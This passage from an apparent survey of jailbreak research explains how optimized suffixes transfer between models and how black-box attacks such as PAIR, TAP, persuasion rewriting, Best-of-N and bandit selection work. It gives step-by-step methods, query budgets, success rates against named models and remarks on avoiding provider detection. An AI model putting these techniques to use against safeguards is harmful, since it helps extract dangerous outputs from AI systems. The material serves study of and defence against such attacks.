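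The researchers made two suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and a third using two sizes of each family. They tested all three on five commercial models with 388 new requests, so a suffix had to work on a new request and a new model at the same time.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
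| An instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Pooled: any of the above suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The pooled figures are the highest, but they count up to four attempts per request, three with short suffixes and one with the joined suffix. The paper's text gives pooled figures of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which differ slightly from those in its table. The attack also had more chances to succeed against PaLM 2, because the researchers drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful.

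If the three suffixes had failed on unrelated requests, pooling them would have raised the success rate on GPT-4 to about 65%. The actual rate was 46.9%, so the suffixes must have tended to fail on the same requests. Joining the suffixes into one string helped on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, which more often failed to interpret the long input and replied with a request for clarification.

Claude 2 answered only about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspect that a filter on the chat service blocked some of the others before they reached the model. They also suggest that GPT-3.5 did so badly because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes Vicuna something like a distilled copy of GPT-3.5 (distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs). With images, attacks transfer much better between a model and its distilled copy than between unrelated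 models. If distillation explains the GPT-3.5 result, Claude 2's low figure might only mean that nobody had built an open copy of Claude. Zou and colleagues proposed to test this by distilling Claude and GPT-4 in the same way and checking whether the attack improved.

### A second test on open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used the same optimizer and the three combinations of source models that Zou's group had reported: the smaller Vicuna, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They optimized three suffixes for each combination and tested them on 13 open models.

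Their scoring was stricter. They averaged the success rate over the three suffixes instead of taking the best one or pooling them. They used Llama-Guard, a classifier trained to detect harmful text, to judge the answers. They also subtracted the success rate without any suffix, so if a model answers 8% of the requests without a suffix and 20% with one, the suffix's score is 12 percentage points. The test was easier than the earlier one in one respect, because it used the same 25 requests that the suffixes had been optimized on.

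Even so, the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Some suffixes did transfer to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, another open chat model.

Meade and colleagues then optimized suffixes on the resistant models, using one or two models at a time. These suffixes didn't transfer consistently either, not even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. This second result is harder to interpret because many of the suffixes barely worked even on the models they were optimized on, so they can hardly show whether effective suffixes transfer. On the larger Llama-2, three suffixes optimized directly on the model, for up to 24 hours of computing each, raised the attack success rate by an average of only 4 points.

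The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Zou's group showed that some suffixes transfer to some closed models, and Meade's group showed that a typical run of GCG doesn't produce a suffix that works on most other models. Meade's group also says that transferable suffixes may exist for the resistant models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, which fits the idea that that model's link to Vicuna made it an unusually easy target. They saw little transfer to GPT-4, but OpenAI could have changed the model by then, since Zou's group had told the companies about the attack before publishing it.

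### Learning to refuse without becoming robust

The developers of all three models with no transfer had used preference optimization (RLHF or similar methods) to train them for safety. Meade and colleagues found it much easier to attack other open models that had only learned to imitate examples of good answers and refusals.

Their clearest comparison uses two models built from the same base model. Meta trained one, Llama-2-7B-Chat, with RLHF. The researchers made the other by training the base model to imitate Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. Without an attack, the two looked equally safe. Across five sets of harmful requests, the original gave harmful answers 0% of the time and the imitation 0.2%. GCG broke the imitation within the first few steps, while the original was much slower and harder to break.

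This doesn't show that preference optimization is what makes a model robust. GPT-3.5 was also trained with it and was the easiest commercial model to attack, while the suffixes sometimes failed on OpenChat-3.5, which was trained without it. When Ehghaghi's group attacked successive versions of Tulu 3, GCG worked better after preference training and a further training stage than before them. The amount and kind of safety data probably matter at least as much as the training method, but Meade's group didn't vary the data separately from the method.

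### Transfer to newer models

In a more recent measurement, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used prompt injection to attack AI agents that read emails, make bank transfers and book trips in a simulated environment. GCG optimizes 15 tokens on each side of an instruction hidden in, for example, a calendar entry. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction. A program checks this by looking at what changed in the environment.

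Hofer and colleagues optimized these strings on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. They used only strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time, which avoids the problem with Meade's second experiment.

| Model | Strings made for one task | Strings made for many tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
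| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attack was between a third and three quarters as successful on other models in the Qwen family, even on one with almost 60 times as many parameters. It had almost no success outside the family. Strings made for many tasks transferred better than strings made for one, although they had been less effective on the model used to make them.

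The figures for the larger Qwen models probably overstate what the optimized tokens contributed. The hidden instruction is in plain language, and in one of the four simulated settings it worked on the source model about a quarter of the time without the tokens. Hofer and colleagues didn't subtract this baseline from the transfer results, whereas Meade's group would have. Prompt injection also doesn't have to overcome a model's refusal, so the percentages don't apply directly to jailbreaks.

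The choice of source model may also have made the attack less likely to transfer. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked on Qwen 2.5 more often than the reverse. A suffix that can overcome strong safety training may be more than enough to overcome weaker training. Transfer is harder for an attacker who starts from a small, easily jailbroken model and targets GPT-5.

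### Suffixes that fit their source too closely

Optimizing a suffix for longer doesn't always make it work better on other models. In the four-model run by Zou's group, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 steps, while the loss was falling fast. In the second half, the loss leveled off and the success rate began to drop. This looks like overfitting, where the program improves the suffix late in the search by exploiting details of the source models that other models don't share.

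Something similar can happen when a suffix is reused on other requests. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested suffixes that GCG had optimized on Mistral-7B for one request each. On other requests, suffixes with a high final loss worked 71.3% of the time, and those with a low loss 46.3%. But running the search for 500 steps instead of 10 still raised success from 30% to 36%, so it doesn't follow that attackers should stop early. The final loss also depends on how unlikely the target phrase was to begin with, so the two groups may differ in more than how thoroughly GCG had optimized them.

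Choosing the suffix with the lowest loss is a poor way to find a universal one, as the results of Xiao's group also suggest. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) optimized a universal suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 25 requests and tested it on 30 others. The suffix with the lowest loss worked on 23% of the test requests. When they also tried the best suffix from each earlier step, 83% of the requests had at least one suffix that worked. The 83% figure allows more than a hundred attempts per request, so it doesn't show that a typical earlier suffix was better.

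Liao and Sun found that failed suffixes with a low total loss often had a high loss on the first token of the target phrase. The model then began with a word like "Sorry" and never produced the rest of the phrase.

Suffixes that work on new requests are easier to find than suffixes that work on other models, at least when the models are weakly defended. Meade's group optimized suffixes on 25 requests to four models that had been fine-tuned only on examples. The suffixes worked better on 25 new requests from the same collection than on the original ones, and they also worked on requests about quite different subjects. But suffixes optimized on such models had failed completely on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

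### What two models need to have in common

Ball and colleagues looked for the reason inside the models. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its activations. Earlier research had found that one direction in this space is closely tied to refusal. To calculate it, researchers subtract the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

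r = mean(a | harmful) − mean(a | harmless)

Adding r to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Ball's group then measured how far a suffix s moves a request p away from refusal:

push = a(p) · r − a(p + s) · r

If a request scores 10 along the refusal direction by itself and 4 with the suffix, the push is 6.

Researchers generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tested each suffix on the other requests. Suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often on every model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one made little difference. Push also helped predict which suffixes would transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, but too few transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to analyze.

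To test whether push helps make a suffix general, the researchers changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to also reward push. The share of request-suffix combinations that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, but fell to about 1% when the reward was too strong. So push has some effect, but most of what makes a suffix general remains unexplained.

If suffixes work by moving activations, they should transfer best between models that represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from three families. They gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and, for each prompt, found the 100 others with the closest activations. They counted two models as similar if these lists of neighbors largely agreed. They then ran more than 10,000 jailbreak prompts of 33 kinds on every model. When two models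 were very similar, a prompt's strength on one always predicted its success on the other well. When they were less similar, the results varied widely.

Angell and colleagues also ran something close to the experiment that Zou's group had proposed. They trained a "student" model from one family to imitate a "teacher" from another, using only the teacher's answers to harmless requests. The student's activations became more like the teacher's, and GCG suffixes optimized on the trained student worked on the teacher more often than suffixes optimized on the student before training. This happened with all three pairs of models they tried.

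That makes the guess about Vicuna and ChatGPT much more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Together with Meade's experiment, it also suggests that a copy of a model is easy to attack because it doesn't inherit the original's robustness, and that attacks on the copy then have a better chance of working on the original.

Similarity between models explains less about transfer when the models come from different families. Wertheizer and colleagues measured how similarity correlated with the transfer of GCG suffixes among 13 models. The correlation was 0.91 within families but −0.34 between them, and other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. Perhaps some models are vulnerable to almost any suffix, which would matter more than their similarity to the source model. Angell's group had also used many kinds of jailbreak, most of them quite unlike a string of optimized tokens.

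The evidence on transfer within a model family is more consistent. According to *One Leak Away* (2025), a simple classifier using the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat can predict with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak will transfer to a version fine-tuned from it. A company that builds its product on an open model therefore gives attackers a good substitute to practice on, even if it keeps its own version secret.

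Wertheizer's group used the same idea for a defense, training models to represent harmful requests differently from a reference model. On Mistral-7B, this cut the success rate of transferred suffixes from 36% to 1.1%. The training also pushed the model directly toward refusal, so the improvement doesn't come from the difference in representation alone.

### Why images transferred worse than text

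Carlini's group had found images to be the easiest way to jailbreak a model whose weights they had, but these images appear to transfer less well than text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that accept pictures. An optimized image always jailbroke the model it was made for but almost never worked on another, even one with the same language model or vision network. Optimizing one image on eight models at once, the approach that had helped GCG, jailbroke all eight but no others.

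The exceptions were near-identical models. When two models started from the same weights and differed only in some additional training data, an image optimized on one raised the other's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was optimized on. An image optimized on eight models closely related to the target usually worked almost as well on the target as on those eight.

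Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the optimizer too much freedom. There are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, but around 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images of 512 by 512 pixels. With so many options, the optimizer could find a separate trick for each of eight models and combine them in one image, without finding anything the models have in common. This would explain why attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one.

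Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a different explanation. Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still encode their intermediate results differently. Suppose the first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. The second uses the same representation, rotated, with weights rotated to match, so the outputs are identical. Any change to x then affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a vector δ directly to the internal representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation in H dimensions, even the best δ for the first network has on average only about

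√(2 / (πH))

of its effect on the second, and is as likely to help as to hurt. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for a language model, that is 1.2%.

In the models Schaeffer's group attacked, a component called an adapter turns pictures into vectors for the language model, and each model's adapter learns a different format. Gupta and colleagues argue that an attack image therefore acts like a change to the model's internal representation, while text is an input that all the models share.

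Their experiments mostly support this. The researchers optimized 80 vectors that didn't have to match real tokens and placed them before the request. These vectors jailbroke the model they were optimized on but rarely any independently developed one, although they did transfer between versions fine-tuned from a single Llama model. Text suffixes optimized on two of the image-reading models transferred to others with success rates from 0% to 100%, and tended to do better on models that contained the same language model. Attacks also transferred when the researchers skipped the adapter and directly optimized the vectors it outputs, which suggests that the adapter is the obstacle.

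The theory explains why text attacks can transfer between models, but it doesn't predict when they will. Suffixes failed to transfer between Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna even though both models use the same tokens. Real networks differ in what they compute as well as in how they encode it.

Later work suggests that a better attack can partly overcome the problem with images. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image jailbreaks that do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to a loss that made images overfit the source model. The new attack restricts which images the program may try and rewards answers with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. This favors the explanation by Schaeffer's group, who had said that transfer might require tighter constraints on the image and warned that their own failures didn't prove it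 impossible.

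## Attacks that work without gradients

Suffixes made on an open model often fail on a closed one, so an attacker may do better to work on the closed model directly. The attacker still proposes, scores and updates prompts in a loop, but without gradients the proposals must come from another source, such as random edits, a second language model or a list of known jailbreaks.

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens for exact scoring, so an attacker who can score enough candidates without a shortlist may not need the gradient.

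### Random edits to a suffix

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, dropped it altogether. They wrote a prompt by hand that contains the request and ends in a suffix of 25 tokens. Their program then repeats three steps:

1. It replaces a few neighboring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
2. It sends the prompt to the target model and reads off the probability that the answer begins with a chosen word, usually "Sure".
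3. It keeps the edit if that probability rose, and otherwise undoes it.

A run has up to 10,000 steps. The program can restart up to ten times, but rarely needs to.

The one-word target had the weakness that Zou's group had predicted. With 60-token suffixes, the model often answered an unrelated request. This was less of a problem with 25-token suffixes, probably because the hand-written prompt already specifies how the answer should continue, so the suffix only has to make the model produce the first word.

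For hard requests, they also started the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier one, as Jia's group did with GCG. The results below are for 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and random search | Search from an earlier suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
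| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own prompt | 72% | not reported | 100% |

How much the prompt contributed depends on the model. On GPT-3.5, the prompt alone accounted for all of the attack's success. On GPT-4o, the standard prompt never succeeded and adding random search barely helped, but a prompt rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests without any search. On a model trained specifically to resist GCG, the standard prompt plus search succeeded on 12% of requests, while a different prompt alone succeeded on 90%. On the Llama models, the prompt never succeeded by itself, but the search started from it, so these figures don't show how well the search would work without it.

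Random search needs the target model's token probabilities. OpenAI's service returned them for the 20 most likely tokens. That was enough, but identical queries gave slightly different values, so an edit could seem to help by chance. Providers can block attacks that rely on these probabilities. Two earlier attacks stopped working when OpenAI changed how one setting affected the probabilities it reported. Anthropic didn't report any, so the researchers tried suffixes found by attacking GPT-4 on Claude. These succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests to four Claude models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but failed on every request to Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus.

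### Attacker models that revise their prompts

With text alone, a program that makes random edits learns almost nothing from a refusal. A language model can read the refusal and rewrite the prompt in response. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built an attack on this idea, called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement):

1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt.
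2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge decides whether the answer is a success.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model sees the prompt, the answer and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again.

In the pineapple example, the target might ignore the fruit and describe the weather in Oslo. The attacker model could infer that the request looked like a mistake and present it as a word game next time. The attacker model has access to all its earlier attempts, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

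PAIR usually runs 30 of these exchanges in parallel for three rounds each, so it sends up to 90 queries and revises each first attempt at most twice. Chao and colleagues found that many short exchanges worked well. Much of PAIR's success may therefore come from having 30 different first attempts.

PAIR, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker, tried 100 requests on each target model. It succeeded on 88% of them against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3% against an early Claude model and 0% against Claude 2.1. A jailbreak of Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents.

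The paper reports that PAIR averaged 24 queries per successful jailbreak of GPT-4, but that average excludes the 52 requests where PAIR used all 90 queries and failed. If failed attempts are counted, an attacker would need about 120 queries per jailbreak of GPT-4 and about 2,200 per jailbreak of Llama-2.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) extended PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round, the attacker model writes four variants of every current prompt. A second model, the evaluator, discards variants whose request has changed. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. The attack runs for at most ten rounds.

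Mehrotra and colleagues ran both attacks on the same 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator and judge.

| Target | PAIR success | PAIR queries per request | TAP success | TAP queries per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
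| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

Most of the gain came from branching. When the attacker model wrote one variant per prompt instead of four, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, close to PAIR's 44%. Without the check for off-topic prompts, success fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places for the next round and push out the useful ones.

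PAIR and TAP almost always failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model on which GCG had succeeded 54% of the time, yet TAP succeeded on GPT-4 nine times out of ten. Readable prompts seem to transfer better than suffixes. Of the 42 TAP prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, while none of 50 GCG prompts made on Vicuna did. However, none of the 42 TAP prompts worked on Llama-2. Researchers still use PAIR and TAP to test the models of 2026.

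Some later attacks search over conversations instead of single prompts. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) evolves simulated conversations. Within ten attempts per request, it succeeded on all 50 requests with Qwen3-8B and 96% of them with Llama-3.1-70B. Doubling the number of attempts added little on these two models, but more robust models needed more.

### Rewriting a request once

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a persuasion attack that does not use failed attempts to revise later ones. They collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as appeals to logic or authority, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 230 rewritten requests that had worked before. The resulting model rewrites a new request with one technique at a time, and each rewrite goes to the target in a new conversation.

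A "trial" in this paper is one pass through all 40 techniques. After three trials, or up to 120 prompts per request, the attack had succeeded on 68% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, 86% to GPT-3.5 and 88% to GPT-4. After ten trials, all three rates were above 90%. The attack never succeeded on two Claude models in three trials.

Zeng's group gave PAIR as many prompts as the persuasion attack used in three trials, and PAIR reached a 30% success rate on Llama-2, so the persuasion attack's lead on that model doesn't come from more attempts. It may come from training on rewrites that had already worked, or from the variety that 40 techniques guarantee.

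The paper suggests that more capable models may be easier to persuade because they understand the arguments better, citing early trials in which GPT-4 was persuaded more often than GPT-3.5. After three trials the difference was one request out of 50, which is too small to support the idea. The finding that different principles of persuasion work on different models is better supported, and *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) also reports it. *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method by passing a score back to the rewriting model so that it can refine its prompts.

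### Training the attacker

Zeng's rewriting model learned by imitating successful prompts. With reinforcement learning, an attacker model can learn from its own attempts. It writes a prompt, the target answers, and a score for the answer serves as the reward, so training makes successful kinds of prompt more likely. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, write the goal as

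maximize E[ R(x, q) ] − β · KL( ρ ‖ ρ₀ )

Here x is the request, q is the text that the attacker model ρ adds to it, and R is the reward. The second term penalizes ρ for moving away from an ordinary language model ρ₀, which keeps the prompts readable, and β sets the size of the penalty. RLHF has the same objective, except that here the reward is for harmful answers. The best possible attacker under this objective is

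ρ*(q | x) ∝ ρ₀(q | x) · exp( R(x, q) / β )

In other words, it writes the same prompts as the ordinary model, but writes the successful ones much more often. This suggests a way to avoid training. The attacker can draw N prompts from the ordinary model and keep the one with the highest reward. Beetham and colleagues prove that this falls short of the optimal attacker's expected reward by at most

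KL( ρ* ‖ ρ₀ ) / (N − 1)

Each extra sample improves the guarantee, but it is weak until N is large compared with the divergence. If an ordinary model would almost never write the best prompts, N may have to be very large.

In practice, fairly small numbers were enough. Beetham's group used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to add at most 30 tokens to each request. They compared this attack with AdvPrompter, which alternates between searching for good suffixes and training a larger attacker model to write similar ones. The figures are averages over six target models.

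| Attempts per request | GPT-2, no training | AdvPrompter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 46% |
| 10 | 60% | 73% |
| 100 | 79% | 87% |
| Preparation time | 37 seconds | 22 hours |

GCG reached an 86% success rate with one suffix per request, but took about 15 minutes to find each suffix. GPT-2 could generate more than 10,000 suffixes in that time.

The trained attacker did better at every budget, though its lead shrank from 13 points to 8 as the number of attempts grew. GPT-2 is far less capable than the chat models it attacked, and TAP jailbroke GPT-4 with prompts from Vicuna-13B, so an attacker model evidently doesn't have to be as capable as its target. However, TAP used GPT-4 for scoring. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the attacker's strength, since AdvPrompter's model was larger and specially trained. It is also unclear whether a stronger attacker would have succeeded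 against Claude, where PAIR and the persuasion attack had low success rates.

A reasoning model can also act as the attacker. It can plan several messages ahead within one conversation and change the plan after each reply, while PAIR has to start over with every prompt. Reinforcement learning has also become a standard tool for attacking published defenses, and Nasr's group used it for this purpose.

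### Trying the same request many times

The simplest attack only proposes prompts and scores the answers. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) randomly changed the spelling of a request while keeping it readable, then sent it to the target model. They repeated this with new random changes, without using the results of earlier attempts, until an answer counted as harmful or the program had made N attempts.

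With 10,000 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of 159 HarmBench requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once in plain language worked on 0.6% of requests to Claude and none to Gemini. Most successes on the Claude and GPT models came early. With 100 attempts per request, the attack already succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4o, and the run cost $9.

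If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that all K = 90 attempts fail is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%, so the attacker succeeds about 60% of the time. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 can therefore look very vulnerable to an attack with PAIR's budget. With 460 attempts, the chance of success rises to about 99%.

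### Why real requests depart from the formula

The formula describes a single request, but attack success rates are averages over many requests, and p varies between requests. Suppose p is 2% for half the requests and zero for the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 90 attempts the attacker has succeeded on 42% of requests, not the 60% the formula gives for a uniform 1%, and will never get beyond 50%.

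Real data look more like this second case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 41% of requests within 100 attempts. If all requests had been equally hard, it would have complied with more than 99% of them within 1,000 attempts, but it complied with only 78% within 10,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) worked out the general relationship in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Using the data from Hughes's group, they confirmed that each request on its own follows the formula, so its chance of surviving shrinks exponentially. The average over requests rises much more slowly, because after many attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from a few very resistant requests. Hughes and colleagues had found that the average roughly follows a power law:

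−log(ASR) ≈ a · N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants for each model. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this happens when the density of requests near p = 0 is a power law, proportional to p^(b−1). Llama-3-8B was an exception, with an average that rose faster than a power law. This fits the explanation, because every request to it succeeded within the budget, so it had no group of very resistant requests.

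This makes it possible to forecast large attacks from small ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If an attacker has made n attempts per request, the forecast for a larger number N is

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n / N)^α

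A low value of the exponent α means that many requests are resistant. With α = 0.4, for example, an attack that succeeds on 60% of requests after 100 attempts should reach 84% after 1,000. In tests, forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts based on results at 100 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

Feng and colleagues also show that testing attacks with only one attempt per request can rank them in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the request did worse than a specialized attacker model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

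Some spellings of a request are also more likely to work than others. Suppose one spelling in 20 works a fifth of the time and the others never do. The average chance is again 1%. An attacker who tries 90 spellings once each has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who picks a single spelling and asks for 90 answers has only a 5% chance, because 19 in 20 spellings never work. Hughes and colleagues found the same contrast. With 500 attempts per request, varying the spelling succeeded on 22 times as many requests to GPT-4o as repeating the plain request did, and on 3.5 times as many to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt that had worked once produced a harmful answer again only about 20% of the time.

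Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models the two kinds of repetition separately. The chance that variant a of request b succeeds is

p = min( 1, exp(−α_b − η_ab / T) )

In this formula, α_b is the request's basic resistance (unrelated to the α above), η_ab is an additional barrier that differs between variants, and T is the temperature, which sets how randomly the language model picks tokens. The barriers follow an exponential distribution for each request. The statistical model has five parameters. After fitting them to at most 100 variants per request, Biroli could predict results for up to 10,000.

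Biroli's model contradicts the power law. It implies fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution does, so the share of unbroken requests eventually falls faster than any power law. An earlier result supports this: the forecasts by Hughes's group were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak. But Biroli tested only five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly added random noise to the embeddings instead of changing the text. The two theories give similar predictions for moderate numbers of attempts and differ most for very large numbers, where there is the least data.

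The formula can also fail when attacks use feedback. PAIR and TAP change their prompts after each refusal, so p should rise from one attempt to the next. Even if the judge rarely makes mistakes, one becomes likely over 10,000 attempts, so Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves.

### Learning which known attack to use

By 2026 an attacker could choose from many published jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice as a bandit problem, a name that comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler has to spend some coins to learn which machines pay out, but wants to put most of the coins into the best one.

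One attack treats 70 known jailbreaks like slot machines with unknown odds and learns which ones work best. The program gives them equal weights at first. For each practice request, it picks one jailbreak at random, favoring those with higher weights. A judge marks the answer as harmful or not, and the program raises or lowers that jailbreak's weight accordingly. After about 9,000 practice requests, it uses what it has learned on 1,239 new ones. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every practice request would have taken more than 600,000 queries.

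Across 15 open-weight models, the best bandit method beat a random choice of jailbreak by an average of 37 percentage points. It succeeded on 85% of requests even when they came from a subject it had not trained on, such as finance or health care, while the best single jailbreak averaged 73%. The bandit method does better because it fits the choice of jailbreak to the model. On GPT-OSS-20B, the jailbreak that did best overall worked only 6% of the time, but the bandit method found others and reached 49%.

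The paper's headline figure of 97% allows five different jailbreaks per request. It is also partly due to the requests, since the models gave harmful answers to 44% of them without a jailbreak. When the researchers left only the ten weakest jailbreaks in the collection, choosing among them at random succeeded about 20% of the time, which is worse than using no jailbreak, while most of the bandit methods still reached about 50%.

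The weights the program learns on one model also work on closely related models. Weights learned on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 87% on the 27-billion-parameter version, two points below weights learned on the larger model. In a small test on Grok, a commercial model, weights learned on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached only 21%.

### What each attack needs

| Attack | Access to the target | Other requirements | Attempts per request |
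| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | weights | a powerful GPU | about 256,000 scored candidates |
| Random search | probabilities of the first token | a hand-written prompt | up to 10,000 per run |
| PAIR | text | attacker model and judge | at most 90 |
| TAP | text | attacker model and evaluator | 12 to 116 on average |
| Persuasion | text | fine-tuned rewriting model and judge | up to 400 |
| Best-of-N | text | judge | 100 to 10,000 |
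| Bandit selection | text | 70 known jailbreaks, judge, 9,000 practice queries | 1 to 5 |

An attacker who runs GCG on an open model pays for computing time, and nobody else sees the failed candidates. A commercial provider charges for queries and can see them, so heavy probing risks detection, as Shukla and colleagues point out. An attack that needs 30 queries is much harder to notice than one that needs 10,000.

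The attacks' success rates are harder to compare than their requirements. PAIR's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat was 4% in the original paper, 0% when Mehrotra's group ran it and 30% when Zeng's group did. The three groups used different judges and different numbers of queries, and one used a different set of requests.

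## How success is counted

GCG's success rate varies as much between studies as PAIR's. Zou's group reported that GCG jailbroke Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56% of requests. For the same model, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported 31.8%, and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) reported 3%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reported 34%, 4% or 18%, depending on the judge.

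The first three studies used different requests, so differences between judges may explain only part of the spread. In the last study, GCG produced one answer to each of 50 requests, and three judges counted 17, 2 and 9 successes among those same 50 answers.

### Matching words

The earliest tests of a jailbreak's success were searches of the model's output for the target text. Carlini's group looked for toxic words, and Zou's group for an exact string. This method is almost always right about whether the text appeared, but it only works if the attacker wants particular words, and a request for instructions can be answered in countless ways.

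For such requests, Zou's group reversed the rule. A program searches the answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I cannot", and counts a success if it finds none. This is a poor substitute for the stated standard, a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, because irrelevant answers also count as successes, such as "Oslo is the capital of Norway" in the pineapple example.

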